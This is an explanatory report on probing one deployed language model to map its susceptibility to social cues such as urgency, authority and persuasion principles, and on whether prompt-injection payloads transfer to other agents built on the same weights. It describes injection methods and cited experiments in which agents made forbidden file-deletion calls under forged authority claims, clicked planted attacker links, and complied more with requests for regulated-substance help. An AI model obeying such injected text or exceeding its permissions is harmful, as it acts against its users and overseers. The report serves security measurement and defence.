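# Probing one deployed language model to find weaknesses shared by other agents built on it

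## What does it mean to probe one copy of a model in order to attack others?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Its behaviour comes from its weights, a very large set of numbers that a developer produces by training the model on data. Training is expensive, but the finished weights are easy to copy, so a company can run the same model for millions of people at once and sell access to other companies, which build their own products on it. Many of these products are AI agents, systems that read email, browse the web, place orders or write and run code for a user, often with little supervision.

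Almost anyone can open an account with a model's developer and send the model questions. An attacker could use this access to study the model in private and might find, for example, that a looming deadline makes it less careful. The same may be true of every agent that runs on those weights, including agents that belong to strangers. The attacker could then leave text that exploits the weakness in places where those agents will read it.

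### One model, two agents

Two companies can build different agents on the same model. For example, one company builds a calendar assistant for an office employee, which reads invitations and emails and can accept, move or cancel meetings. Another builds a purchasing agent for a small manufacturer, which compares suppliers' web pages and can place orders. Both companies rent the same model, so the two agents run on identical weights. Each running copy of the model, with its own conversation and settings, is called an instance.

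The model itself only turns text into text. The software around it, called the harness, gathers the text to feed in, reads the reply, carries out any action the reply calls for (cancelling a meeting, for example) and feeds the result back. All the text the model receives at each step is its context. This includes the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions for the agent, as well as the user's request, the history so far and whatever the agent's tools have returned.

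Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) formalize this in *Breaking Agent Backbones*. The model is a function *m* from contexts to outputs. The harness, *f*, consists of four functions: one builds the first context from the user's request, one turns each output into the next context and runs any tools along the way, one decides when to stop, and one formats the final answer. They treat *m* as stateless, so its output depends only on the current context. An agent appears to remember its earlier steps because the harness puts a record of them back into the context.

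In this notation, the calendar assistant is the pair (*m*, *f*) and the purchasing agent is the pair (*m*, *g*). They share *m* but have different harnesses and contexts. The question in this report is whether a weakness that *m* shows in contexts built by an attacker also appears in the contexts that *f* and *g* build.

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025 and found that nearly all of them rely on three model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. They describe this as a potential single point of failure but also see an advantage, because evaluators can concentrate on a handful of models. Each family contains several models and many versions, and nine of the 30 agents let the customer choose among suppliers, so the index doesn't show how many agents run on identical weights at any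 one time.

### How text becomes an attack

A language model receives instructions and data in a single stream of text. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces many security problems of language-model applications to this fact. It compares the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database executes commands that an attacker typed into a field meant for data.

In prompt injection, an attacker exploits the missing boundary by supplying text, called the payload, that the model treats as instructions. The injection is direct when the attacker is the user, and indirect when the attacker hides instructions in content that the agent will read on someone else's behalf. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect injection and demonstrated it against real products, including Bing's chat service, which ran on GPT-4.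 An attacker might put a payload in a meeting invitation to make the calendar assistant send the employee's other appointments to an outsider, or on a supplier's page to make the purchasing agent place an order that the manufacturer doesn't want.

Prompt injection overlaps with jailbreaking, but Natanzi and Tang (2026) distinguish the two in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*. Jailbreaking a model means making it break its safety policies. An injected request to order printer paper breaks no safety policy, and the only thing wrong with it is who made it. Training a model to refuse harmful requests may therefore do little against this kind of injection.

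Researchers usually report results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. The rate means little without a definition of success. Bazinska and colleagues count a model as exploited whenever the inserted text changes its output. They separately score how close the output came to the attacker's goal, from 0 to 1. Counting every change in output gives a higher rate than counting only attempts in which the agent completes the action the attacker wanted.

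Repeating an attack also raises the chance that it works at least once. If a payload works 2% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. In an early post on testing agents, CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation within NIST, recommended measuring success over several attempts and looking at results for individual tasks as well as the average.

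CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model. Success rates varied widely between models, and more capable models were not reliably safer.

### The threat in four steps

Natanzi and Tang list several types of attacker and note that a realistic one may take on more than one role, starting as an ordinary user, then planting text on a public page and waiting for an agent to retrieve it. The attacker considered here does the same, but also probes one copy of the model to measure its weaknesses.

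The attacker starts with ordinary black-box access to a model, meaning they can send inputs and see outputs but cannot see the weights or the model's internal activity. NIST points out that the degree of access varies, since some services also reveal the probability the model assigned to each word or let the user adjust how random the output is. At this stage the attacker probably knows the model's public name but has no view of other people's agents, including their system prompts and, in many cases, which model they run on.

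Next, the attacker sends the same request many times, with and without a framing, and compares the replies. A framing is a cue added to the request, such as a deadline or an official's name. Researchers who study persuasion in language models make the same comparison for different reasons. If behaviour changes consistently when the cue is present, the attacker has found a response tendency. The attacker then knows something about how *m* behaves, but only in contexts the attacker created.

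Results from a chat window may also not transfer because the attacker's words arrive there as the user's, whereas a payload arrives as part of a document. Bazinska and colleagues classify the two separately because a model takes direct text as an instruction, while indirect text has to divert it from instructions it already has. A model that yields to urgent requests from a user may therefore not yield to the same requests in a web page.

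After taking these measurements, the attacker writes a payload. The attacker can test drafts on their own copy of the model and revise them, which makes this part of the work adaptive. But they still have to guess which tools the target has, what its user has asked for and what checks are in place. Greshake and colleagues suggested that not knowing these details may hinder the attacker less than it would with ordinary malware, since a model given only a goal may work out the details. That was a qualitative observation about the models of 2023. Later models are much better at working towards a goal over many steps, which probably strengthens the point in that respect, although developers have also trained newer models to resist injected instructions.

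Finally, the attacker places the text. NIST calls this ability resource control, meaning that the attacker can change something the model will take in while it runs. The attacker may put the text on a public page for an agent to retrieve, or email it directly to the target. Either way, the attacker loses most of the feedback that the earlier steps relied on. The attacker could adapt the text during preparation, but it is fixed once released unless its effects are visible from outside, as an order would be to the supplier who receives it.

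The attacker also doesn't know whether the harness will let the action through. Staufer and colleagues found that some browser agents ask the user to confirm payments and logins. HubSpot's agent builder requires approval of actions by default, but its customers can switch that off. It helps to write the chance of harm as a product:

P(harm) = P(the agent reads the payload) × P(the model follows it, once read) × P(the action goes through, once attempted)

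An attacker who probes a copy of the model learns about the middle term. The other two depend on the harness, the user and where the text is placed, so the calendar assistant and the purchasing agent could be equally easy to persuade but carry very different risks.

### Two claims and three kinds of transfer

The threat depends on two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that an outsider can map a model's response tendencies from its outputs alone. The second is that what the outsider finds on one copy also works on others, which researchers call transfer.

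An attacker can map a model's tendencies correctly and still find that the attack does not transfer. For example, urgency might sway the bare model but have little effect on an agent whose system prompt contains two pages of purchasing rules. Conversely, an attack can transfer without any mapping. Participants in the CAISI contest made roughly 600 attempts each on average, and in later tests some of their successful attacks also worked on models and in scenarios they were not written for. Such attacks can come from trial and error alone, so evidence that payloads transfer does not establish that probing for tendencies is dangerous. Someone would have to show that the map leads to better payloads than the same number of blind attempts.

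Transfer itself covers three situations that call for separate evidence:

- **Same weights, different agent.** A payload tested on the calendar assistant meets the purchasing agent. The model is identical, and only the harness and the context differ.
- **Related weights.** The developer has updated the model, a customer has fine-tuned it (trained it a little further on new data), or someone has distilled it, which means training another model, usually a smaller one, to imitate its outputs. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that distillation may silently pass a large model's exploitable defects to every model that learns from it.
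- **Unrelated models.** A different developer trained the second model separately, so a common weakness would have to come from similar data or similar methods. CAISI reports that certain families of attacks did cross between models, possibly because the models share weaknesses in how they follow instructions. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models tended to work on the less robust ones, but not the other way round.

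Published terminology doesn't clearly separate these cases. NIST calls an attack "transferable" if it affects models other than the one it was found on, so the term doesn't cover an attack that works on two agents sharing a model. Such an attack is closer to what NIST calls "universal", which means that it works across a range of separate queries. A transfer figure for rival models therefore provides little evidence about whether an attack on the calendar assistant would also work on the purchasing agent. Agents with identical weights are presumably the easiest case for the attacker, but differences between their harnesses could still make the attack fail.

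### Where the worry comes from

Computer scientists made this argument about operating systems long before anyone applied it to language models. In *Building Diverse Computer Systems*, Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997) observed that a method for breaking into one computer works on all computers with the same configuration. To introduce variety, they altered a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, so that it added between 8 and 64 bytes of random padding to certain blocks of memory. This stopped a known attack on a Linux printing program because the attack relied on an exact distance in memory.

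In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) used the observation to argue against Microsoft, whose Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. They argued that worms such as Slammer spread quickly because they "did not have to guess much about the target computers". Spare machines protect against random faults, but not against an attack that can reach them all and exploit a flaw they share. Only variety limits that kind of failure, so Geer and colleagues proposed that no operating system should exceed half of the installed base in a critical industry or in government.

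Two years later, Geer quantified the danger in *monoculture on the back of the envelope*. If each machine has a chance *x* of infection and a company has *y* machines, the chance that at least one is infected is 1 − (1 − *x*)^*y*. If one infection then spreads to all the rest, a company with 5,000 machines has an even chance of losing them all when the risk per machine is only about 1 in 7,200.

Critics questioned the assumption about spreading. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) argued that the analysis in the 2003 report, which he had co-written, was too simple. The Storm worm had reached at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, because computers with the same software still differ in their firewalls, updates and settings. Diversity also costs money and expertise, and two operating systems are little better than one, compared with the hundreds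 of varieties of potato in South America. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, went further and defended a monoculture as sensible if it comes with automated diversity of the kind Forrest and colleagues had tried.

Schneier's point about settings applies here too, since two harnesses around one model resemble two offices that run Windows behind different firewalls. But different harnesses may not protect as well as different settings do. A few random bytes can defeat an attack that needs an exact memory address, while a payload in plain language doesn't depend on an address, and its meaning survives a good deal of change in the surrounding text. However, a model's response can vary between runs and with the rest of its context, so such a payload is also less dependable than a classic exploit. The first difference helps the attacker and the second hinders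 them, and the record of software worms isn't enough to tell which is larger.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) explains why everyone might end up on the same model. It studies two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The firms then choose in random order, each taking the remaining candidate it ranks highest. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does best to adopt whatever the other does, even though the two firms together would hire better people if both kept their human evaluators.

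The harm comes from lost independence and doesn't require an outside shock. When both firms use the algorithm, the one that chooses later gets the second name on the same list, with the same errors in it. An independent ranking would often put someone else first, and under one of the result's two conditions, when independent rankings disagree in this way, a ranking's first choice is better on average than its second. The other condition is that the firm choosing later gains when its rival uses a less accurate ranking.

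*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a tight bound on the loss from monoculture in a related hiring market. It concludes that monoculture seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare in that market, but it leaves the question open for other models of algorithmic monoculture.

Neither model includes an attacker, so neither bears on whether payloads transfer, but the incentive they describe applies here too. A developer who picks a language model for an agent will reasonably pick the best one available, and so will the next developer. Supply also favors sharing models. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that AI systems are easy to duplicate, which lets a model's developer spread the cost of training over millions of instances. The company behind the calendar assistant has no reason to ask what the purchasing agent runs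 on, and would gain little by choosing a weaker model just to be different.

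## How can a response tendency be measured from the outside?

A single reply is weak evidence of a response tendency. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so a model may comply with a prompt once and refuse it the next time. A request that succeeds with a deadline attached might also have succeeded without one. Testers therefore make the same comparison as the attacker, sending the request repeatedly with and without the cue.

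### Matched prompts

Suppose a tester wants to know whether urgency makes a model less careful about purchases. The tester writes a request to approve a supplier's order without a second quote, and a second version that adds only a sentence saying the offer ends tonight. Each trial starts a new conversation so that earlier replies can't influence later ones, and the tester uses a fixed rule to decide which replies count as compliance. Researchers at the Wharton School used this kind of comparison to try human persuasion techniques on a language model.

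Call the compliance rate *p*₀ without the cue and *p*₁ with it. The estimated effect is *p*₁ − *p*₀. With *n* trials in each arm of the experiment, the standard error of that estimate, meaning the typical size of its chance error, is

√( [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / *n* )

If the model complies in 10% of 200 trials without the deadline and 20% of 200 trials with it, the difference is 10 points and the standard error is about 3.5 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so it runs from about 3 to 17 points. The tester can be fairly sure that this deadline raises compliance, but can't tell whether it adds only a few points or nearly triples the rate.

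The same arithmetic gives the number of trials needed. For an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 10% to 20% at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 196 trials per arm. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% takes about 680 per arm, or nearly 1,400 queries in all, which a script can still run easily.

Published experiments are sometimes much smaller. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) reports four studies that each vary only one factor. One varied the framing of an injected instruction, testing GPT-4o-mini on 20 scenarios per framing. The difference between authoritative and neutral framings had a p-value of 0.054, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. If the rates were near 10% and 20%, the margin of error on the difference would be about 22 percentage points either way, so a p-value this close to the threshold in such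 a small experiment is poor evidence for or against an effect of authority.

*Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) describes a method from a study of 14 models that both isolates variables and is adaptive. Combining the two takes care, because once a tester revises an attack to suit each model, the models no longer receive the same text, and a difference between their results may come from the revisions.

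### What the control has to contain

Adding a sentence about a deadline also makes the prompt longer, and the sentence may supply a reason to act as well as convey urgency. To isolate the cue, the control prompt needs text of similar length and content.

Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, made this kind of comparison with agents that had a file-deletion tool. In every trial, the system prompt gave the agent read-only access and the user asked for a deletion. Only the record in the agent's memory varied. When the record stated that the agent's permissions had temporarily increased, the three models tried to delete files in 53 of 150 trials. They made no attempts in 150 trials under each of the other conditions: a record of equal length that gave an operational reason for the deletion, a record forbidding deletion, and no record. GPT-4.1-mini made 50 of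 the 53 attempts, and GPT-5.5 made none.

Another of Leong's experiments shows why a tester needs a suitable control. Under a system prompt that did not prohibit deletion, GPT-5.5 deleted files in 84% of trials after a calm request with no claim of authority, and in 81% after a calm notice that cited an institutional source. It deleted files in none of the trials after a notice full of override markers. The model was ready to act on a polite request, and the most overt display of authority stopped it. An attacker who had tried only the calm notice would have wrongly concluded that the claim of authority caused the deletions.

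### Why more trials of one wording do not help

Two hundred trials of one sentence about a deadline measure the effect of that sentence. "Urgency" covers any number of other sentences, and their effects may be very different. Suppose the effect varies between wordings with a standard deviation of *τ*. If the tester spreads *n* trials per arm evenly over *k* wordings, the standard error of the average effect is roughly

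√( *τ*²/*k* + [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / *n* )

More trials shrink only the second term. If *τ* is 25 points and the tester uses one wording, repeating it cannot bring the total error below 25 points. Using 25 wordings cuts the error from wording to 5 points. In the worked example, with the same number of queries, 200 trials per arm on one wording leave a total error of about 25 points, while eight trials per arm on each of 25 wordings leave about 6 points.

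The formula assumes that the wordings are a fair sample of the urgent messages that matter. Nobody has a list of all such messages to draw from, so in practice the result applies to messages produced in the same way as the wordings.

Leong measured how much results can vary between messages. GPT-5.1 wrote 50 new messages containing false claims of authority, and Leong tried each one ten times on 15 models. The analysis plan was fixed beforehand, and the system prompt prohibited deletion. GPT-4.1-mini made the forbidden call in 24% of trials on average, but its rate on individual messages ranged from 0 to 100%. Twelve of the 50 messages worked at least half the time, and 29 never worked, so a tester who had picked one message at random would have had a 58% chance of seeing no success. These counts imply a standard deviation between messages of at least about 30 points, which makes the 25 points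 assumed above look reasonable for this model.

Among the other models, GPT-4o-mini made the call in 2% of trials, GPT-4o made it in 0.4%, and the remaining 12 never made it. All ten of GPT-4o-mini's failures came from one message, which worked every time. Leong concludes that a rate measured with a fixed prompt reflects "prompt-specific exploitability" rather than a general vulnerability of the model.

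Repeats of one message can also provide less information than their number suggests. In a larger experiment with 29 models, Leong calculated the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between messages rather than between repeats of the same message. It was 0.97 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and zero for GPT-5-nano. A standard formula for clustered samples estimates the equivalent number of independent trials by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of repeats per message and *ρ* is this correlation. With 50 messages and ten repeats of each, the 500 trials are equivalent to about 51 independent trials for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 500 for GPT-5-nano.

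An attacker can use a message that works ten times out of ten on GPT-4o-mini, even though the average success rate over all 50 messages is 2%. The attacker would then have found a payload but not a response tendency, and would have little idea which other wordings might work.

### How much the surroundings matter

The text around the attack can change the result as much as the attack's wording does. These figures from Leong show the share of trials in which a model made the unwanted deletion call.

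| Change | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| New attack messages instead of one fixed message, permissive system prompt | o4-mini | 96% | 0% |
| Restrictive system prompt instead of a permissive one, fixed message | o4-mini | 96% | 40.5% |
| Messages written by Claude instead of GPT-5.1 | GPT-4.1-mini | 28.8% | 5.6% |
| Conversation ends with a user message instead of a tool result | GPT-4.1-mini | 28.8% | 5.2% |
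| Conversation ends with a user message instead of a tool result | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 19.2% | 54.8% |
| Different server configuration under the same model name | GPT-4.1 | 21.6% | 0.8% |

The two conversation layouts differed in several ways besides the final message, so the table doesn't show which difference changed the rates. But switching layouts lowered the rate for GPT-4.1-mini and raised it for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, so a tester can't measure models in one layout and apply the same correction to all of them to estimate their rates in the other.

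This complicates the attacker's plan, since the attacker can't see the contexts that other people's harnesses build. A careful tester averages over many wordings, layouts and system prompts, but the result still applies only to the range of contexts the tester thought to include.

Some services return a code, called a fingerprint, that identifies the server configuration behind a reply. In the last row of the table, GPT-4.1 made the call in 16 of 74 trials with one fingerprint and in 1 of 126 with another, under the same conditions. Leong reached the hosted models through an institutional gateway and couldn't confirm which version answered, so two requests to one model name may not have reached identical copies of the model.

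Results can also go out of date. GPT-5.4 made the call in every trial in July 2026 and in none on 19 August, though Leong had changed the script and the wording in between, so time may not be the reason. Results were steady over a single day, when two sessions with GPT-4.1-mini gave 148 and 146 deletions in 150 trials each.

### Scoring the replies

A rate depends on the scoring rule as well as the prompts. According to *AutoPI* (2026), benchmarks for agents usually score each attack with a program that inspects the agent's tool calls or the state of its environment after the attack. Some also use a judge, another language model that reads the output, for criteria a program can't check.

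A program applies its scoring rule consistently, but someone has to choose the rule, and that choice affects the measured rate. In the experiment with 29 models, Leong scored the same 14,294 trials in three ways. Counting only deletion calls that named the protected folder gave an average attack success rate of 1.21%. Including calls that named a folder containing it raised the rate to 12.9%, and counting every deletion call raised it to 20.2%.

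The first version of the paper reported only the 1.21%. In a revision dated October 2026, Leong gives all three figures and warns readers not to cite the first version for its headline results. Leong fixed the narrow rule before collecting the data, so it couldn't have been picked to suit the results. But the rule was flawed, because deleting a parent folder would normally delete the protected folder inside it. The 12.9% comes from a more sensible rule, but Leong chose it after seeing the data.

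Keyword matching can fail more badly. Leong originally used a list of phrases to detect replies in which a model recognised that a claim of authority was forged, and the list flagged 148 of 150 replies from GPT-4.1-mini. In a repeat of the experiment, it flagged all 150. Two judge models read the new replies, and they never both concluded that a reply called the claim fabricated. Nearly all the replies had used the listed phrases to say that there was no sign of fabrication.

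Judges make errors. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of compliant replies and wrongly flags 5% of the others as compliant. If these error rates are the same in both arms, the measured difference is (0.90 − 0.05) times the true one, so a true effect of 10 points appears as 8.5, and a true effect of zero still appears as zero.

A judge whose errors depend on the cue can produce a false effect. This could easily happen, because the judge is also a language model and may react to an official's name in the text. If it wrongly flags 5% of replies in the plain arm and 15% in the authority arm, the test will show a 10-point effect even if no reply was compliant. Testers can guard against this by hiding the framing from the judge and having people check a sample from each arm. High agreement between judges isn't enough, since they may share a bias. Leong's two judges agreed almost perfectly when labelling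 replies in another experiment, but no person audited their labels, and one of them, GPT-5.5, graded some of its own replies.

A rate of zero also needs checking. All of GPT-5.5's original trials in the 15-model test ended in technical errors, which the software recorded as if the model had declined to act, so the resulting zero was meaningless. Leong reran the trials and still found no deletions. Elsewhere, Gemini 3 Flash Preview carried out none of 50 authorised deletions in one conversation layout, so its 0% under attack in that layout doesn't show that it can resist an attack. A tester can catch this problem by adding trials with legitimate requests and checking that the model acts on them.

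### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when its context looks like a test. If it is equally suspicious with and without the cue, it may refuse almost everything, which would hide a real effect of the cue. If the cue makes the scene look staged, the measured difference includes the effect of that suspicion. GPT-5.5 refused to act on notices full of override markers, possibly because it recognised an attack, recognised a test, or had learned to avoid certain words. Its outputs alone don't distinguish these explanations.

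Asking the model what it thinks is an imperfect measure, because the question is another cue that can change its response. Leong told models to examine their context for suspicious claims before acting. GPT-4.1-mini then made the deletion call in 6 of 150 trials under one version of this instruction and in all 150 under another, which also told it to continue and answer the user. Claude Sonnet 4.6 expressed suspicion about a neutral maintenance note in all 150 trials. Without the neutral note for comparison, this suspicion could have been mistaken for skill at spotting forgeries.

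Testers can make a test scenario less artificial by starting from records of real agents at work. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which the security company Gray Swan took 85 such records, inserted an attack at a point that an outsider could plausibly reach, and let the model under test continue from there. The report cautions that a model can behave unexpectedly when it continues another model's work. The more realistic setting may therefore introduce a new oddity, because the model starts partway through a task with a history it didn't produce.

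An attacker's trials on a private account may also look like tests to the model, while the calendar assistant processes the payload during ordinary work. The trials could therefore understate or overstate the payload's effect.

### Automated search for weaknesses

The methods so far assume that the tester already has a cue in mind, but defenders also use software to find weaknesses that nobody has thought of. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that uses one language model to write test questions for another. The tool divides its questions between unexplored topics and close variations on questions that the target has already got wrong. It then groups the errors by how the target failed as well as by subject. To find where each weakness ends, it compares the errors with similar questions that the target answered correctly.

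Huang and colleagues tried the tool on 12 models, starting from the questions in five existing benchmarks. In searches that began from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, GPT-4o-mini failed 65% of the questions and Grok 4.1 Fast failed 47%. The tool steers towards questions the models are likely to fail, so these figures don't estimate how often they make mistakes in ordinary use. To learn how common a weakness is, a tester has to write new questions after the search and measure the failure rate on those.

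The tool also works only with questions that have a checkable answer. A response tendency rarely shows up as one wrong answer, since agreeing to an urgent request may be reasonable. A search for social weaknesses would therefore have to compare pairs of replies, such as the reply to an urgent request and the reply to the same request without the urgency.

Anthropic's open-source tool Petri tests more open-ended behaviour. An auditor model holds simulated conversations with the target, playing its users and tools, and a judge model scores the transcripts. This lets a defender explore many situations quickly, but the results depend on a model's judgement and on how convincing the simulation is. Petri's findings are therefore good candidates for matched experiments with a stricter scoring rule.

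Automated attackers make comparisons between models harder. *AutoPI* points out that a fixed set of attacks measures robustness only against that set, while a real attacker can change the text. An attacker that learns, however, can fit some targets better than others. For its 85-record test, Gray Swan used an attacker it had trained against Claude models, and *Beam Model Technical Report* advises caution in comparing models for that reason. A low success rate against another developer's model may partly reflect the attacker's training on Claude models.

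A search that keeps the most successful of many attempts tends to keep a lucky one, so the winner needs a separate test. Leong used a program that rewrote its messages in response to results to attack a version of GPT-4.1-mini whose prompt included a defence. Within 62 queries, the program found a message that worked in three of five trials. The message then worked on all 120 new tasks, so the small sample had understated its success rate. A similar program made 900 queries to Claude Sonnet 5 without success. When Leong later retested GPT-4.1-mini, the attack no longer worked.

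## Do authority, urgency and other social cues change what models and agents do?

Social cues change what many language models do, but the size of the effect varies widely by cue, model and setting. The largest experiment compares matched prompts in a chat window. Others plant persuasive text in web pages, give agents deadlines, or let people argue with agents for days.

### Persuasion in a chat window

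The psychologist Robert Cialdini groups persuasion techniques into seven principles. People tend to defer to experts and officials (authority), to act consistently with what they have already agreed to (commitment) and to say yes to people they like (liking). They also return favours (reciprocity), want what is about to run out (scarcity), copy what others do (social proof) and favour members of their own group (unity).

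Cialdini later joined researchers at the Wharton School to test whether these principles work on language models. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all set to reason before answering. Every request was for help making a regulated substance. The team used a pilot to choose six substances, from different pharmacological groups, that the models sometimes helped with and sometimes refused.

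For each principle, the team wrote a persuasive prompt and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type, 126,000 in all. A judge model scored each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance, and it agreed well with two human raters (a correlation of about 0.73). Overall, the persuasive prompts raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%.

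| Principle | Control | Persuasive prompt | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Commitment | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Liking | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% | 7 |
| Scarcity (a countdown) | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Unity | 23% | 45% | 22 |

Compliance rose in all 21 pairings of model and principle, and 19 of the rises were statistically significant. Each row pools 18,000 conversations, so chance error is small. The standard error of the 10-point rise for authority is about 0.7 points if the conversations are independent. That error doesn't include variation between wordings, and Meincke and colleagues warn that effects depended heavily on how they put each principle into a prompt. They advise against using the figures to rank the principles.

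Commitment accounts for a large part of the average rise. In that condition, the model first answered an easier, related request, so its own answer was already in the context when the harder request arrived. Commitment produced a 36-point rise, while the other six principles averaged about 12 points. An attacker who plants text in a web page has no conversation in which to get that first answer, so the commitment result is probably the least relevant to indirect injection.

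The choice of substances also affects the result. A cue can't raise compliance if a model already complies every time, and it may do little if the model is certain to refuse. The pilot removed both kinds of case, so the 16-point rise applies to borderline requests.

An earlier experiment found a much larger effect. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) ran 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, an older model that doesn't reason before answering. Social cues raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%. When the request was to insult the user, an endorsement from a famous expert raised compliance from 32% to 72%, and a short time limit raised it from 13% to 85%.

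In the later experiment, authority added only 10 points and scarcity 9. The models' written reasoning sometimes described flattery as an attempt to win them over, so reasoning may offer some protection. But the requests and the wording had also changed, so reasoning may explain only part of the difference.

### Persuasive text in web pages

In the Wharton experiments, the user tries to jailbreak the model through persuasion, whereas a persuasive web page has to divert an agent from a task someone else gave it. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, tests agents for this on copies of six popular websites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn.

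The benchmark combines 18 ordinary tasks with 35 payloads, for 630 combinations. Each payload pairs one of Cialdini's principles with one of five manipulation techniques from earlier research on jailbreaking. It appears in text that an outsider could plausibly edit, such as a post or the details of a calendar event. An attack succeeds when the agent clicks a planted button or link that leads to the attacker's site. Requiring the agent to complete a harmful action would be a stricter test, but after the click the attacker controls what the agent reads.

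Six models each attempted all 630 combinations once, and 948 of the 3,780 attacks succeeded, or 25%.

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate | Principles with the most successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 13% | Social proof, commitment |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22% | 17% | Reciprocity |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 83% | 20% | Commitment, reciprocity |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 27% | Authority |
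| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 30% | Reciprocity |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 43% | Authority |

All six models date from 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones, so these rates are weak evidence about current products. Llama 4 Maverick's rate is probably low partly because it had trouble operating the websites at all. Across all models, agents ran out of steps in 639 runs after encountering the injected text, so an attack that fails to redirect an agent may still stop it from finishing its work.

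Korgul and colleagues report each principle's share of the successful attacks. Social proof accounts for 18.1%, commitment (which they call consistency) for 17.9%, reciprocity for 14.1%, scarcity and authority for 13.7% each, liking for 11.9% and unity for 10.4%. Each principle appeared in 540 runs, so these shares can be converted into the chance that an attack using that principle works. Social proof worked in 32% of attempts, commitment in 31%, authority and scarcity in 24% each, and unity in 18%.

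Every payload used one of the principles, and there was no neutral version for comparison. The results therefore allow comparisons between principles but don't show how much any of them adds to a plain instruction. Unity ranks last in this benchmark but produced the second-largest rise in the Wharton results, which seems to support Meincke and colleagues' warning against ranking the principles.

Of the benchmark's results, the profiles of individual models come closest to the map of weaknesses an attacker would want, but they rest on few successful attacks. Only 80 worked on GPT-5, an average of about 11 per principle, so chance could easily add or remove several successes for any one principle. The profiles would need a second run on new payloads before anyone could treat them as stable traits of the models.

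Even if the profiles are real, other features of an attack mattered more than the choice of principle. Buttons produced 735 of the 948 successes, and links produced the other 213. Each task used only one of the two, so some of that gap could have come from differences between the tasks. To check this, Korgul and colleagues repeated one email task with button and link versions of the same 35 payloads. Buttons worked in 46% of attempts and links in 6% on both GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 3.7. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 66% and 9%. By comparison, the best principle beat the benchmark's average by about 7 percentage points.

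Where the text appeared also made a large difference. On the copy of LinkedIn, attacks on the three open models worked 52% of the time in a profile's "About" section and 4% of the time in an unrelated post. When the user told the agent to look in the "About" section, the rate there rose to 59%.

Tailoring payloads to the user's request also made attacks more successful. For two tasks, the team changed at most a fifth of each payload to refer to that request. In 210 attempts per version, the success rate rose from 3.3% to 18.6% on the calendar task and from 6.7% to 16.7% on the food delivery task. The effect varied by model: on the delivery task, DeepSeek-R1 became slightly less vulnerable and GPT-5 never failed in either version. Korgul and colleagues caution against generalising from two tasks. Another reason for caution is that they chose these two as the most vulnerable, yet the untailored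 success rates are far below the benchmark's average.

The benchmark also measures how often an attack that worked on one model worked on another. Attacks that worked on GPT-5 also worked on the other five models 82.5% of the time on average, with a high of 90% on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Attacks that worked on DeepSeek-R1 worked on the others only 39.1% of the time, and 26% of the time on GPT-5. Korgul and colleagues conclude that an attacker could develop payloads against the most robust model and expect them to work on weaker ones.

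Much of this asymmetry comes from the models' different failure counts and would appear whatever the reason for the overlap. GPT-5 failed on 80 combinations and DeepSeek-R1 on 273, with 71 in common. Those 71 make up 89% of GPT-5's failures but only 26% of DeepSeek-R1's. Llama 4 Maverick also illustrates this, since it was the least capable of the six models but had few failures, and the attacks that succeeded against it worked on the other models about 70% of the time.

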